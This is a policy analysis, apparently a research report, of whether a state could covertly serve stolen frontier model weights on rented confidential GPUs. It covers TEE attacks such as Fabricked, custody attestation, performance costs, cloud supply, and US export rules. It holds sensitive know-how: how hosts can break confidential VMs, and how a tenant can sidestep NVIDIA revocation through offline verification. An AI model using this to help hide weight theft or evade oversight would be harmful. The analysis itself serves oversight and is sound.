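A hostile provider may not always need physical access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines that researchers published in 2026. It exploits how the processor sets up memory routing during start-up. The attack gives the host full access to the virtual machine's memory and lets it forge the machine's attestation reports. The researchers report a 100% success rate.

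AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to describe the same flaw in milder terms, as a possible loss of integrity on some Zen 5 products. AMD does promise to resist attacks from the hypervisor, such as this one, and has released or scheduled fixes. A provider could leave its servers unpatched, but attestation lets a tenant check the firmware version and refuse an old one.

Asad and colleagues mention an earlier case in which researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret that attestation relies on in AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. As with Fabricked, a provider could have used the flaws on its own machines until they were fixed. A tenant planning a long operation cannot know which undiscovered flaws its host may find.

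Software side channels reveal less, but they are harder to eliminate. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a toolkit that records these signals from AMD virtual machines and uses statistics and machine learning to estimate how much they leak. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool for Intel machines that traces which parts of memory a program uses, down to individual cache lines (the small blocks in which a processor fetches data). AMD treats both kinds of observation as known and out of scope, but it has added ciphertext hiding to Zen 5, and a feature that prevents the hypervisor from using performance counters to observe a virtual machine.

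To use these tools, the provider must deliberately analyse a tenant's program, whereas it collects power and traffic readings anyway. The tools show how a program behaves, so they might help identify the type of workload, but a pattern of memory use would not by itself prove that the weights were stolen.

### What independent testing found in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues examined the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. In 2020 and 2021, other researchers had reconstructed AI models by watching memory and PCIe traffic on ordinary machines. Confidential computing now encrypts both, which Gu and colleagues expect to make reconstruction much harder. They looked for what a hostile host could still see and reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

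They found leaks in several places:

- **Commands to the GPU.** The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves the information that organises the queue readable. In some cases the length of a message is enough to identify the type of command with high accuracy. A hostile host could also alter the queue so that commands run in the wrong order, repeat or get skipped.
- **Timing.** The researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing gives away a large transfer but little about the sizes of small ones.
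- **Erasing memory.** When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends signed commands to wipe it. The host can't change these commands, but it can read them. It could also tamper with the signal that reports when the wiping is finished, because that signal has no protection.

Gu and colleagues conclude that such leaks can help a host infer what a program is doing and, in some cases, interfere with it. None of the leaks exposed weights, prompts or encryption keys. An overseer might learn that a tenant's GPU is busy and something about the timing of its work, but not which model is running. The tests used only one H100 per virtual machine, so they don't show whether larger multi-GPU systems leak more.

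NVIDIA's documented response is limited. Older drivers signed the wiping commands with a key they also used for other work. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for wiping, one for signing and one for encryption. The researchers found the encryption key still unused and guessed that NVIDIA intends to use it later. They do not attribute the change to their report, and they record no reply from NVIDIA about the other findings. They mainly recommended encrypting the queue information and disguising timing differences. NVIDIA could do both, so these signals may not stay available to an overseer.

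### Proving that a machine is in safe hands

Ordinary attestation identifies a processor and its software but not who has custody of the machine, so a valid report could come from a guarded data centre or from a workbench with an interposer attached. Several groups have proposed ways for tenants to tell the difference.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cloud providers publish the identifiers of their processors. Every Intel processor has a unique identifier, which its attestation reports include in some form. A tenant could look up the identifier and confirm that the machine belongs to the provider.

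A more elaborate scheme uses a second security chip in the server, called a trusted platform module (TPM), which records the software the server started with. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues propose in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that the provider certify the TPM and the tenant compare the TPM's record with the confidential virtual machine's own measurements. The comparison is meant to catch an operator who combines a report from one machine with a certificate from another. The team built a working version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud, but AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements the design needs.

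TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal from September 2026, does not need the extra chip. The organisation that looks after a server signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. The tenant checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. A report forged with a key stolen from a different processor should fail the second check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. The second check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Sakurai designed the system for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation can withdraw a certificate if it sells the machine or finds that somebody has tampered with it.

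Some related arrangements already exist. Intel has its own form of owner-signed certificate, and AMD can issue attestation keys that are specific to a registered cloud company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may have to see a machine in person before a majority votes to add it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors in response to the attacks.

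All these schemes protect a tenant from an impostor posing as a reputable host, but not from the host itself. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the reasoning that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. Sakurai likewise excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines.

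A hospital can reasonably accept this, because a reputable provider has little to gain from attacking it. A state running stolen weights has less reason to trust the provider, which might be willing to help the developer that lost the weights, or come under pressure from that developer's government. Exposing the thief could even improve the provider's reputation. A certificate would only confirm that the server is held by the company best placed to attack it. The state could look for a host loyal to it, but then it would have much less need to hide the model from the host.

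### What a state and a regulator can rely on

A state cannot count on keeping its workload secret from a determined host. The equipment for an attack costs less than renting a large GPU cluster for an hour or two, and the host already has access that an outsider would struggle to get. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for its attack. If Battering RAM really leaves no trace, the tenant might never find out that anyone had looked at its workload.

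Most providers, however, would not make a determined effort to break the protection. A provider would first need a reason to suspect one customer among many, then specialists who could adapt a laboratory attack to its own servers, and probably some preparation before the tenant next starts its workload. An intelligence service working with the provider might manage this. A commercial cloud company almost certainly wouldn't try it on a customer who pays on time. The attacks therefore matter mostly for tenants who are already under suspicion, and they do little to help identify which tenants to suspect.

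These attacks would also be a poor basis for routine oversight, partly because vendors keep fixing the vulnerabilities. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access. AMD considered it outside the threat model but issued fixes in December 2025, with a marker that lets tenants check whether a machine has the fix. The shared weakness in memory encryption will last longer because removing it requires new hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that. A regulator's inspection method could still stop working when providers buy their next generation of servers.

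Routine use would also harm honest tenants. A provider that kept forged attestation keys for inspections could deceive any customer who relied on that kind of report, and so could anyone who stole the keys. Evidence from a tampered machine would be open to challenge, particularly if the method can alter memory as well as read it.

The strongest objection to a regulator relying on these weaknesses is that AI developers need them fixed. RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop most state operations against model weights, calls for TEEs that resist physical attack, and the processors affected by TEE.fail do not meet that requirement. A regulator that depended on the flaws would have a reason to want them left open, and leaving them open would make it easier to steal weights in the first place. Access that authorities design openly and place under legal control would have its own drawbacks,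 but it would not require every provider's hardware to stay vulnerable.

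## Whether a frontier model can be served this way

Confidential mode slows a large model by only a few per cent if the tenant's software is suited to that mode. Memory and the supply of suitable machines limit a state more than the slowdown does.

### Measured losses

The most detailed test on current hardware is Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran each model twice on one server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the performance losses look small, but they also published unfavorable results.

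The main model tested was MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. With 32 requests at a time and answers of 2,048 tokens, it lost about 1.5% of its throughput (tokens produced per second) on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
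| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs, short answers | MiniMax-M2.7 | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 GPU, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU rented from Azure | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors without a GPU | Llama2 7B and 13B | Under 10% |

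NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal inference speed. Only two of the fourteen throughput results in NVIDIA's table show a loss of 2% or less, and the middle of the range is about 3.5%. The advertised figure is closer to a best case than a typical one, though the table overall agrees well with the outside measurements. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but omits it from the table.

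Asad and Grunseid did publish that delay. In their worst case, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds and the time for each later token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds, which someone reading the answers would barely notice.

Renting only confidential CPUs would not be a practical substitute. Chrapek and colleagues found that Llama2 70B, which has 70 billion weights, was too big for the memory attached to one processor. When they spread it over two, it produced text more slowly than a normal reading speed of one word every 200 milliseconds.

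### Where the time goes

The GPU's own arithmetic runs at almost full speed. One loss comes from the encrypted channel through which the CPU sends it work. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds for each submission with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12. The extra time for each round of token generation is then roughly:

extra time = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

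One tested model made about 185 submissions per round, which should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and output fell by a third. Developers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of submissions and having the GPU replay it as one. In a synthetic test, that cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The 34–39% losses have a related cause. Normally the software copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which cut the loss on a single GPU to below 1%. Released versions of the common inference software did not yet include this change as standard. NVIDIA used a similar fix in its own test.

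Encryption between GPUs causes the other main loss, and software cannot remove it. It takes 10–18% of the connection's bandwidth. This matters most while the model reads the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once, so the overall percentage loss is smaller when the answer is longer. For MiniMax-M2.7, the loss fell from 14% with 256-token answers to about 1% with 2,048-token answers, although each figure comes from a single run and could be off by two percentage points. Training requires these exchanges throughout, and the loss there was about 10–13%.

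None of this would deter a state. Even with the 39% loss, an operator would need about 64% more machines for the same output. That is expensive for a business but tolerable for an intelligence service that could not otherwise get the model.

### Fitting the model into memory

Most developers do not disclose the size of their frontier models, so the sizes here are illustrative. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 GB of memory for the weights. A server with eight 192 GB B200 GPUs has 1,536 GB, so the model fits on one server and leaves about 500 GB for working memory, which mostly holds the record of each conversation in progress.

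Three trillion weights at one byte each take 3,000 GB. Two servers nominally have 3,072 GB, which leaves less than 5 GB of working memory per GPU. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory as 183 GB per GPU, which is too little to fit the weights on two servers, so a tenant would in practice want three.

| Illustrative model | Memory for weights | B200 servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 1 |
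| 3 trillion weights, half a byte each | 1,500 GB | 1 on paper, 2 in practice |
| 3 trillion weights, one byte each | 3,000 GB | 2 on paper, 3 in practice |

Storing each weight in half a byte is an established way to save memory, but it can make a model slightly less accurate. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 this way. Confidential mode uses only 0.7 GB of memory per GPU. Older hardware has much less memory available. Eight of the 94 GB H100s that Chrapek and colleagues rented would hold 752 GB.

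Developers already protect valuable models with confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a project in which Dell and SpaceXAI protect proprietary weights on Blackwell GPUs at customers' own sites.

### Links between servers

A model that needs two or three servers has to send data between them. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested. The data instead has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the transfer. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work that put the limit for confidential H100 machines at 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without the protection. The tenant must also encrypt the network traffic, and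 Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a common method.

So a tenant can protect these links today, but the protected links are slow. How much that matters depends on how the tenant divides the model between the two servers. If every layer is split across both, they must exchange results constantly, and the slow link would severely reduce the model's speed. If each server holds half the layers, only one intermediate result per token has to cross. If that result is 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 32 kilobytes, a link carrying 3 GB per second could transfer about 94,000 of them a second, or about 9,400 if encryption took nine-tenths of its capacity. Chrapek and colleagues consider the limit a serious drawback for both arrangements, and for a busy commercial service they may be right. For a small group of users, giving each server half the layers looks workable,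 though nobody has published a test on confidential Blackwell servers.

A larger protected system would avoid the problem. If all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack form one confidential domain, as NVIDIA describes, the rack could hold the three-trillion-weight example several times over. There is less public evidence for protection at this scale. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) announced a technology preview on 17 November, with a demonstration designed around a 397-billion-weight model on four of the rack's GPUs.

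### Which clouds rent confidential GPUs

The machines that are easiest to rent are the least suitable for a frontier model. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists single-GPU machines in many places, but Google does not support joining them into clusters. Google offers the H100 version only as spot rentals, which it can take back at short notice, and "flex-start" rentals, for which the tenant waits until capacity is free (*Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*). The version with an RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, is a preview, but tenants can rent it on demand. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Google offers it in every region that has the ordinary version.

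Microsoft lists one family of confidential GPU machines on Azure, built on the H100. When the machines went on general sale, Hande (2024, *General Availability*) recommended them for small to medium-sized models.

| Service | Confidential GPU | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud A3 High | One H100 | 3 zones: the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio |
| Google Cloud G4 (preview) | One RTX PRO 6000 | 36 zones in the US, Europe, Taiwan, India, Singapore and Indonesia |
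| Azure NCCadsH100v5 | H100 | Eastern US and western Europe at launch in 2024 |

Servers large enough for the one-trillion example are harder to find. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026), a summary of company news, reports that in March the cloud company Corvex deployed confidential B200 servers with encrypted links between GPUs. In October, Jiemian News reported that NVIDIA had extended confidential computing to 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers. The article named Google's A4X Max machines as one product that would get the feature. It also listed CoreWeave, Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but gave no regions or rental terms.

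Supply is growing quickly. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced on 1 December that Amazon's cloud was renting out Vera Rubin racks. It is unclear whether tenants can use these racks, or CoreWeave's, in confidential mode. An overseer should ask each provider for its current list, since a public table may be out of date within months.

### A few servers or a public service

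MiniMax-M2.7 produced 5,717 tokens per second on eight B200s in confidential mode while handling 128 requests at a time. That is about 45 tokens, or 33 words, per second for each request. One server could therefore support a large team of analysts, or more than a hundred automated agents working on a cyber operation. A frontier model would probably use far more weights per token and run more slowly, so the same group might need several servers. A provider could easily have customers who rent that many servers and whom it knows little about.

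Serving the public takes many more servers. At the same rate, one server produces about 494 million tokens a day. If ten million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, serving them would take about 200 such servers running constantly, and more for a larger model or at busy hours.

Confidential computing can work at that scale. Apple is moving some of the AI processing for its devices onto Google's machines, which use confidential Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Apple's description of the system as "capable of operating at a global scale". But Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google engineers built the serving platform together, and a thief could not ask for that help. Apple also announced the arrangement openly in *Expanding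 Private Cloud Compute*, so it is publicly known whose models are running.

Another reason a public service would be hard to keep secret is that anyone could query the model, including the developer it was stolen from. Chrapek and colleagues describe existing methods that check who owns a model by examining its answers or watermarks in them. These would not work on every model, but a state that wanted to hide the theft would be taking an unnecessary risk by offering a public service. Using more machines also creates more places for the protection to fail. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 writes that security depends on the least secure chip and data centre in use. The warning is meant for AI developers, but it would also apply to a thief with 200 servers.

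Small-scale secret use is therefore the case to plan for. It is also harder to oversee, because a rule aimed at very large rentals could miss it.

### Whether a state would need to rent

A state might not need a foreign confidential cloud. It may own enough chips, have a friendly host that will not report it, or find that an open-weight model, which anyone can legally download, is good enough.

This is a good argument for small-scale use in particular. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes linking up to eight of NVIDIA's desktop DGX Spark computers to run "frontier-class" open models such as Muse Spark Open. "Frontier-class" is a seller's term, and such a cluster would be much slower than a B200 server. But the state could run stolen weights of a similar size on the same computers in a government office, without involving a cloud company or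 risking the physical attacks that a foreign host could carry out on its own servers.

Export controls weaken the argument for some states. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that the US has shut down routes for smuggling GPUs to China and that rental prices for cloud GPUs in Asia have since fallen. Whatever caused the fall, China now finds it harder to buy chips and cheaper to rent them.

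Confidential rental would still add something in a few situations:

- The stolen model is clearly better than the open ones, and too large for the machines the state has. Without the first condition there is little reason to run stolen weights at all.
- The state has suitable chips but needs them for training or military work, or wants extra capacity for a few weeks.
- It wants to keep an operation away from its own facilities, or to hide the model from a friendly host that might copy it or tell somebody else.

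A major power with its own data centres would probably rent only to supplement them. A more likely renter is a state with a capable intelligence service and few advanced chips. Even so, most states able to steal frontier weights would probably run them at home if they could.

### What NVIDIA could withdraw

Anyone who rents a confidential NVIDIA GPU relies on certificates and reference values from NVIDIA, a US company, to verify it. Verifying the CPU's evidence likewise depends on Intel or AMD, which are also American. Renters may also be unable to switch to another kind of AI chip. Google, for example, does not let tenants attach its own AI chips, TPUs, to confidential virtual machines.

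If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate, a tenant's verifier that checked for revocation would reject the GPU, and the key service would normally withhold the key to the weights. NVIDIA could stop such a tenant from starting a new session this way, but it would first have to find out which GPU the tenant was using, presumably from the provider. The certificate belongs to the chip rather than the customer, so the suspect could move to another GPU. Revocation would also turn away honest tenants who rented the original GPU later.

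Revocation would have little effect on a session already in progress, because attestation usually happens only at start-up and the tenant's software may not request it again for weeks.

Offline verification is a bigger gap. A tenant can save NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values, then check the GPU's signature on its own computer without ever contacting the company. Microsoft designed its Vera Rubin demonstration with a local verifier of this kind. If the provider updated the firmware, the tenant would need new reference values but could obtain them. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. This would not by itself let NVIDIA block the GPU, because the tenant chooses the verifier and can also mark the GPU as ready by hand.

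A tenant who ignored revocation would lose some protection, because NVIDIA might have revoked the certificate after somebody extracted the GPU's signing key, which a hostile host could use to forge attestation reports. A careful thief might therefore prefer to check for revocation and risk being refused. But revocation cannot shut down a tenant who is willing to do without NVIDIA's assurance about the GPU; only the provider can reliably do that.

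## What export rules and customer checks require before a rental

A provider can turn a customer away much more easily than it can investigate one whose machines are already running. US export rules now require providers in many countries to find out who a large customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it receives. The rules barely cover what the customer runs, except in an exemption for one type of program. A provider can't check whether that exemption applies to a confidential session because it can't see inside.

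### Why renting used to fall outside export law

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A company that rents a remote computer receives none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed companies to let foreigners use software hosted on a US server, provided that they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

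A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips, then sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

The legality of some such arrangements is disputed. BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world for companies headquartered in certain countries, including China. In guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) discussed in June, BIS said that "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already held, but it did not define the term. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's latest statements about the legality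 of past deployments as contestable.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS changed its approach with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Under the rule, in force since 19 November 2026, whether the chips need a licence depends on whom the data centre will serve. The rule does not classify renting out a computer as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, § 744.24, to the export regulations. Under it, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to a customer headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered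 in one of those places. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on the customer's headquarters, so Johnson's article is mistaken in placing the affected data centres in the embargoed countries.

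Several details affect providers directly:

- A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules). Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole.
- Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.
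- A data centre may start serving such customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived. Its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence.
- A data centre that was already doing so before publication has 90 days to obtain a licence, which runs until 17 February 2027. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions".
- BIS reviews applications case by case, so a Chinese customer does not mean automatic refusal.

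The summary of the rule describes due diligence on customers and their owners, not monitoring of the programs they run. But a provider could hardly comply by checking each customer only once, because a small customer might later expand past the threshold or be bought by a company in a listed country. The provider can track both changes through its own allocation records and public registers of companies, without inspecting what the customer runs. It should take legal advice on how often the full text of § 744.24 requires it to repeat the checks and what records it must keep.

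| What the provider has to establish | Where it can find out | Does confidential mode hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent | Identity documents and company registers | No |
| Who owns or controls the customer | Ownership records and questions to the customer | No |
| How much computing power the customer receives | The provider's own records | No |
| Whether the program falls under the exemption | The program itself, or evidence from the customer | Yes |

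The rule appears not to cover machines rented inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and the summary refers to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that rents one of Google's confidential machines in Ohio would be using chips that never left the country, so § 744.24 probably doesn't apply.

It is also unclear how strictly BIS will enforce the rule, because the agency may not have wanted it. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

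### How many GPUs reach the threshold

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

NVIDIA's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, not counting the extra speed it gets from skipping zeros. Multiplying 4,500 by the bit length of 8 gives 36,000 TPP. An eight-GPU server has 288,000 TPP, or 2.4% of the threshold. A tenant would need about 333 GPUs to reach the threshold.

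| Rental | B200 GPUs | Total TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| Three servers | 24 | 864,000 | 7.2% |
| 42 servers | 336 | 12,096,000 | 101% |
| 200 servers | 1,600 | 57,600,000 | 480% |

A state running a stolen model on a few servers for a small group of users would therefore fall far below the threshold, while a public service on 200 servers would be well above it.

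BIS appears to have chosen the threshold mainly with training in mind. It says in its summary that the restrictions will make it harder for companies in listed countries "to train advanced SI models" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). After the summary, it also mentions running models, including for cyber-espionage and weapons development. The sort of cyber operation that worries BIS needs only a few servers, but a threshold low enough to cover such a small rental would also cover a very large number of ordinary business customers.

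NVIDIA advertises about 3.6 exaflops for its newer Vera Rubin rack when it runs models with 4-bit numbers, and about 2.5 exaflops when it trains them. By the same formula, these speeds equal about 14.4 million and 10 million TPP. The official rating depends on how much of the advertised speed the export formula counts, so one rack could be above or below the threshold. A provider that rents out whole racks should get the rating from NVIDIA before it assumes that a single-rack customer is below the threshold.

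It is also unclear whether providers should combine the computing power they supply to all covered customers or count each customer separately. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If BIS uses the combined total, a data centre that already serves several Chinese businesses might need a licence before it takes on even a small one, which would have no effect under separate counting. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how to add customers together as key issues for industry to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

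An intelligence service would presumably not rent under its own name, so the due diligence on indirect ownership matters. But because the rule focuses on headquarters, it gives a provider little reason to trace the owners of a small customer with an address in an unlisted country. The state most likely to need foreign machines may also not be under a US arms embargo.

Two other kinds of US restriction are better suited to a small secret operation because they apply regardless of how many GPUs the customer rents. Section 744.6 of the export regulations restricts the services that US persons may knowingly provide to military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and several other countries. Sanctions can forbid dealings with named organisations. Both are hard to apply if the provider does not know who the customer is.

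### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a website shows each user. BIS cites online retailers and social media companies as examples of businesses that use them, and says that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

Whether the provider needs a licence can therefore depend on which program the tenant runs. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 B200s in Europe, with a total of 36 million TPP. The provider needs a licence if the retailer uses them to run a large language model, but not if it runs its recommender system. The provider may see the same customer and machines in both cases, and confidential mode hides the program that distinguishes them.

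The summary gives the reason for the exemption but does not set a standard of proof, so a provider should ask BIS what evidence it will accept. Some evidence is easy to obtain. The retailer can sign a statement about its intended use, describe its system and explain why it needs so many GPUs, and the provider can confirm that the retailer's website is busy enough to justify them. This evidence would show that the exemption is plausible, but not what the machines are doing on a particular day. A genuine retailer could run its recommender system on half of them and something else on the rest.

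A stricter provider could require a customer that relies on the exemption either to use ordinary machines or to supply technical proof of its workload. The retailer might object that its system processes shoppers' personal data, which is a good reason to want confidential mode. It could still supply technical proof if that is available for its software. If not, the provider could apply for a licence and let BIS decide.

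The exemption probably matters little to a state that needs only a few servers, since a rental that small is below the threshold anyway. It matters more to a company that is based in a listed country and wants to run a stolen model on a commercial scale.

### Could confidential mode count as deliberate ignorance?

A provider that tries to avoid the rule by deliberately staying ignorant takes a risk, because the export regulations have long defined "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others. BIS's guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them.

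A provider that properly investigates a customer's owners does not become wilfully ignorant by selling confidential machines, although it may appear to. The knowledge that triggers § 744.24 concerns where the customer has its headquarters, who its parent is and how much computing power it will receive, and confidential mode hides none of these. For the same reason, the encryption would not excuse a provider that failed to investigate.

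The recommender exemption is harder to apply because the provider doesn't know which program the customer is running. If the customer's claim to the exemption is false, the provider has served a covered customer without a licence, and its defence is that it did not know. I expect that defence to depend on what the provider had noticed before it agreed to the rental.

Guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs. A provider that offers confidential mode to everyone as a standard product could probably still rely on what its customers say. There are good security reasons to sell confidential mode, and the provider gives up only the ability to inspect customers' memory, which providers rarely do in ordinary rentals.

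Warning signs would make the defence much weaker. For example, a company with no visible retail or social media business might claim the exemption, ask for several hundred GPUs and insist on confidential mode. A provider that accepted the order without asking more questions would look as though it preferred not to know. The rule is too new for any court to have tested either case, so a provider should keep a record of what it asked and why it was satisfied.

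### Stolen weights after the end of 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly added a category for model weights, 4E091, to US export rules. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the category covered closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Exporting such weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence.

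BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* notes that BIS planned to rescind it formally in 2026. The November rule does so and removes category 4E091. This changes little in practice, because BIS never enforced the category and a thief would not have applied for a licence. But the category would have given prosecutors an additional charge and providers a regulatory reason to ask whose weights a customer was bringing.

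Running stolen weights can still be unlawful under trade secret law. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal a trade secret or knowingly receive a stolen one, and has a separate offence for theft that benefits a foreign government. The Act can apply to conduct abroad if part of the offence took place in the United States, such as copying the weights from a server there. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner sue. European Union law also prohibits using a trade secret if the user knew, or should have known, that someone else had obtained it unlawfully.

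Weights should normally qualify as a trade secret if they are valuable because they are secret and the developer took reasonable steps to protect them. A developer that has published its weights can't make this claim, and one whose weights have leaked widely online may struggle to.

These laws give a provider little reason to investigate a customer it doesn't suspect. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires both a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate action to avoid confirming it. A provider that has never suspected theft meets neither requirement. Its position changes if the developer sends it credible evidence that a particular tenant is running stolen weights.

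A provider could still ask every customer with a large confidential rental what right it has to use its model. Honest customers should find this easy to answer. A customer running an open-weight model can name it, one running its own model can say who trained it, and one hosting another company's model can show a contract. A thief would lie, so the question would not catch a careful thief. But a false written answer would give the provider grounds to end the contract, and might later help investigators.

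### Customer checks in export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose customer checks as a condition of a licence. In January 2026, it relaxed its policy on some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second, such as NVIDIA's H200. The B200 exceeds the limit, at about 36,000 TPP. According to Baker McKenzie, applicants must provide certifications covering sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

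These conditions concern chips sold to China, so they would not affect a Chinese agency that rents machines in Europe. They could matter if another state tried to rent from a data centre in China. They also show that BIS is willing to make a chip sale depend on who can later use the chip remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes similar requirements elsewhere. For example, when the administration authorised chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, it said the licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

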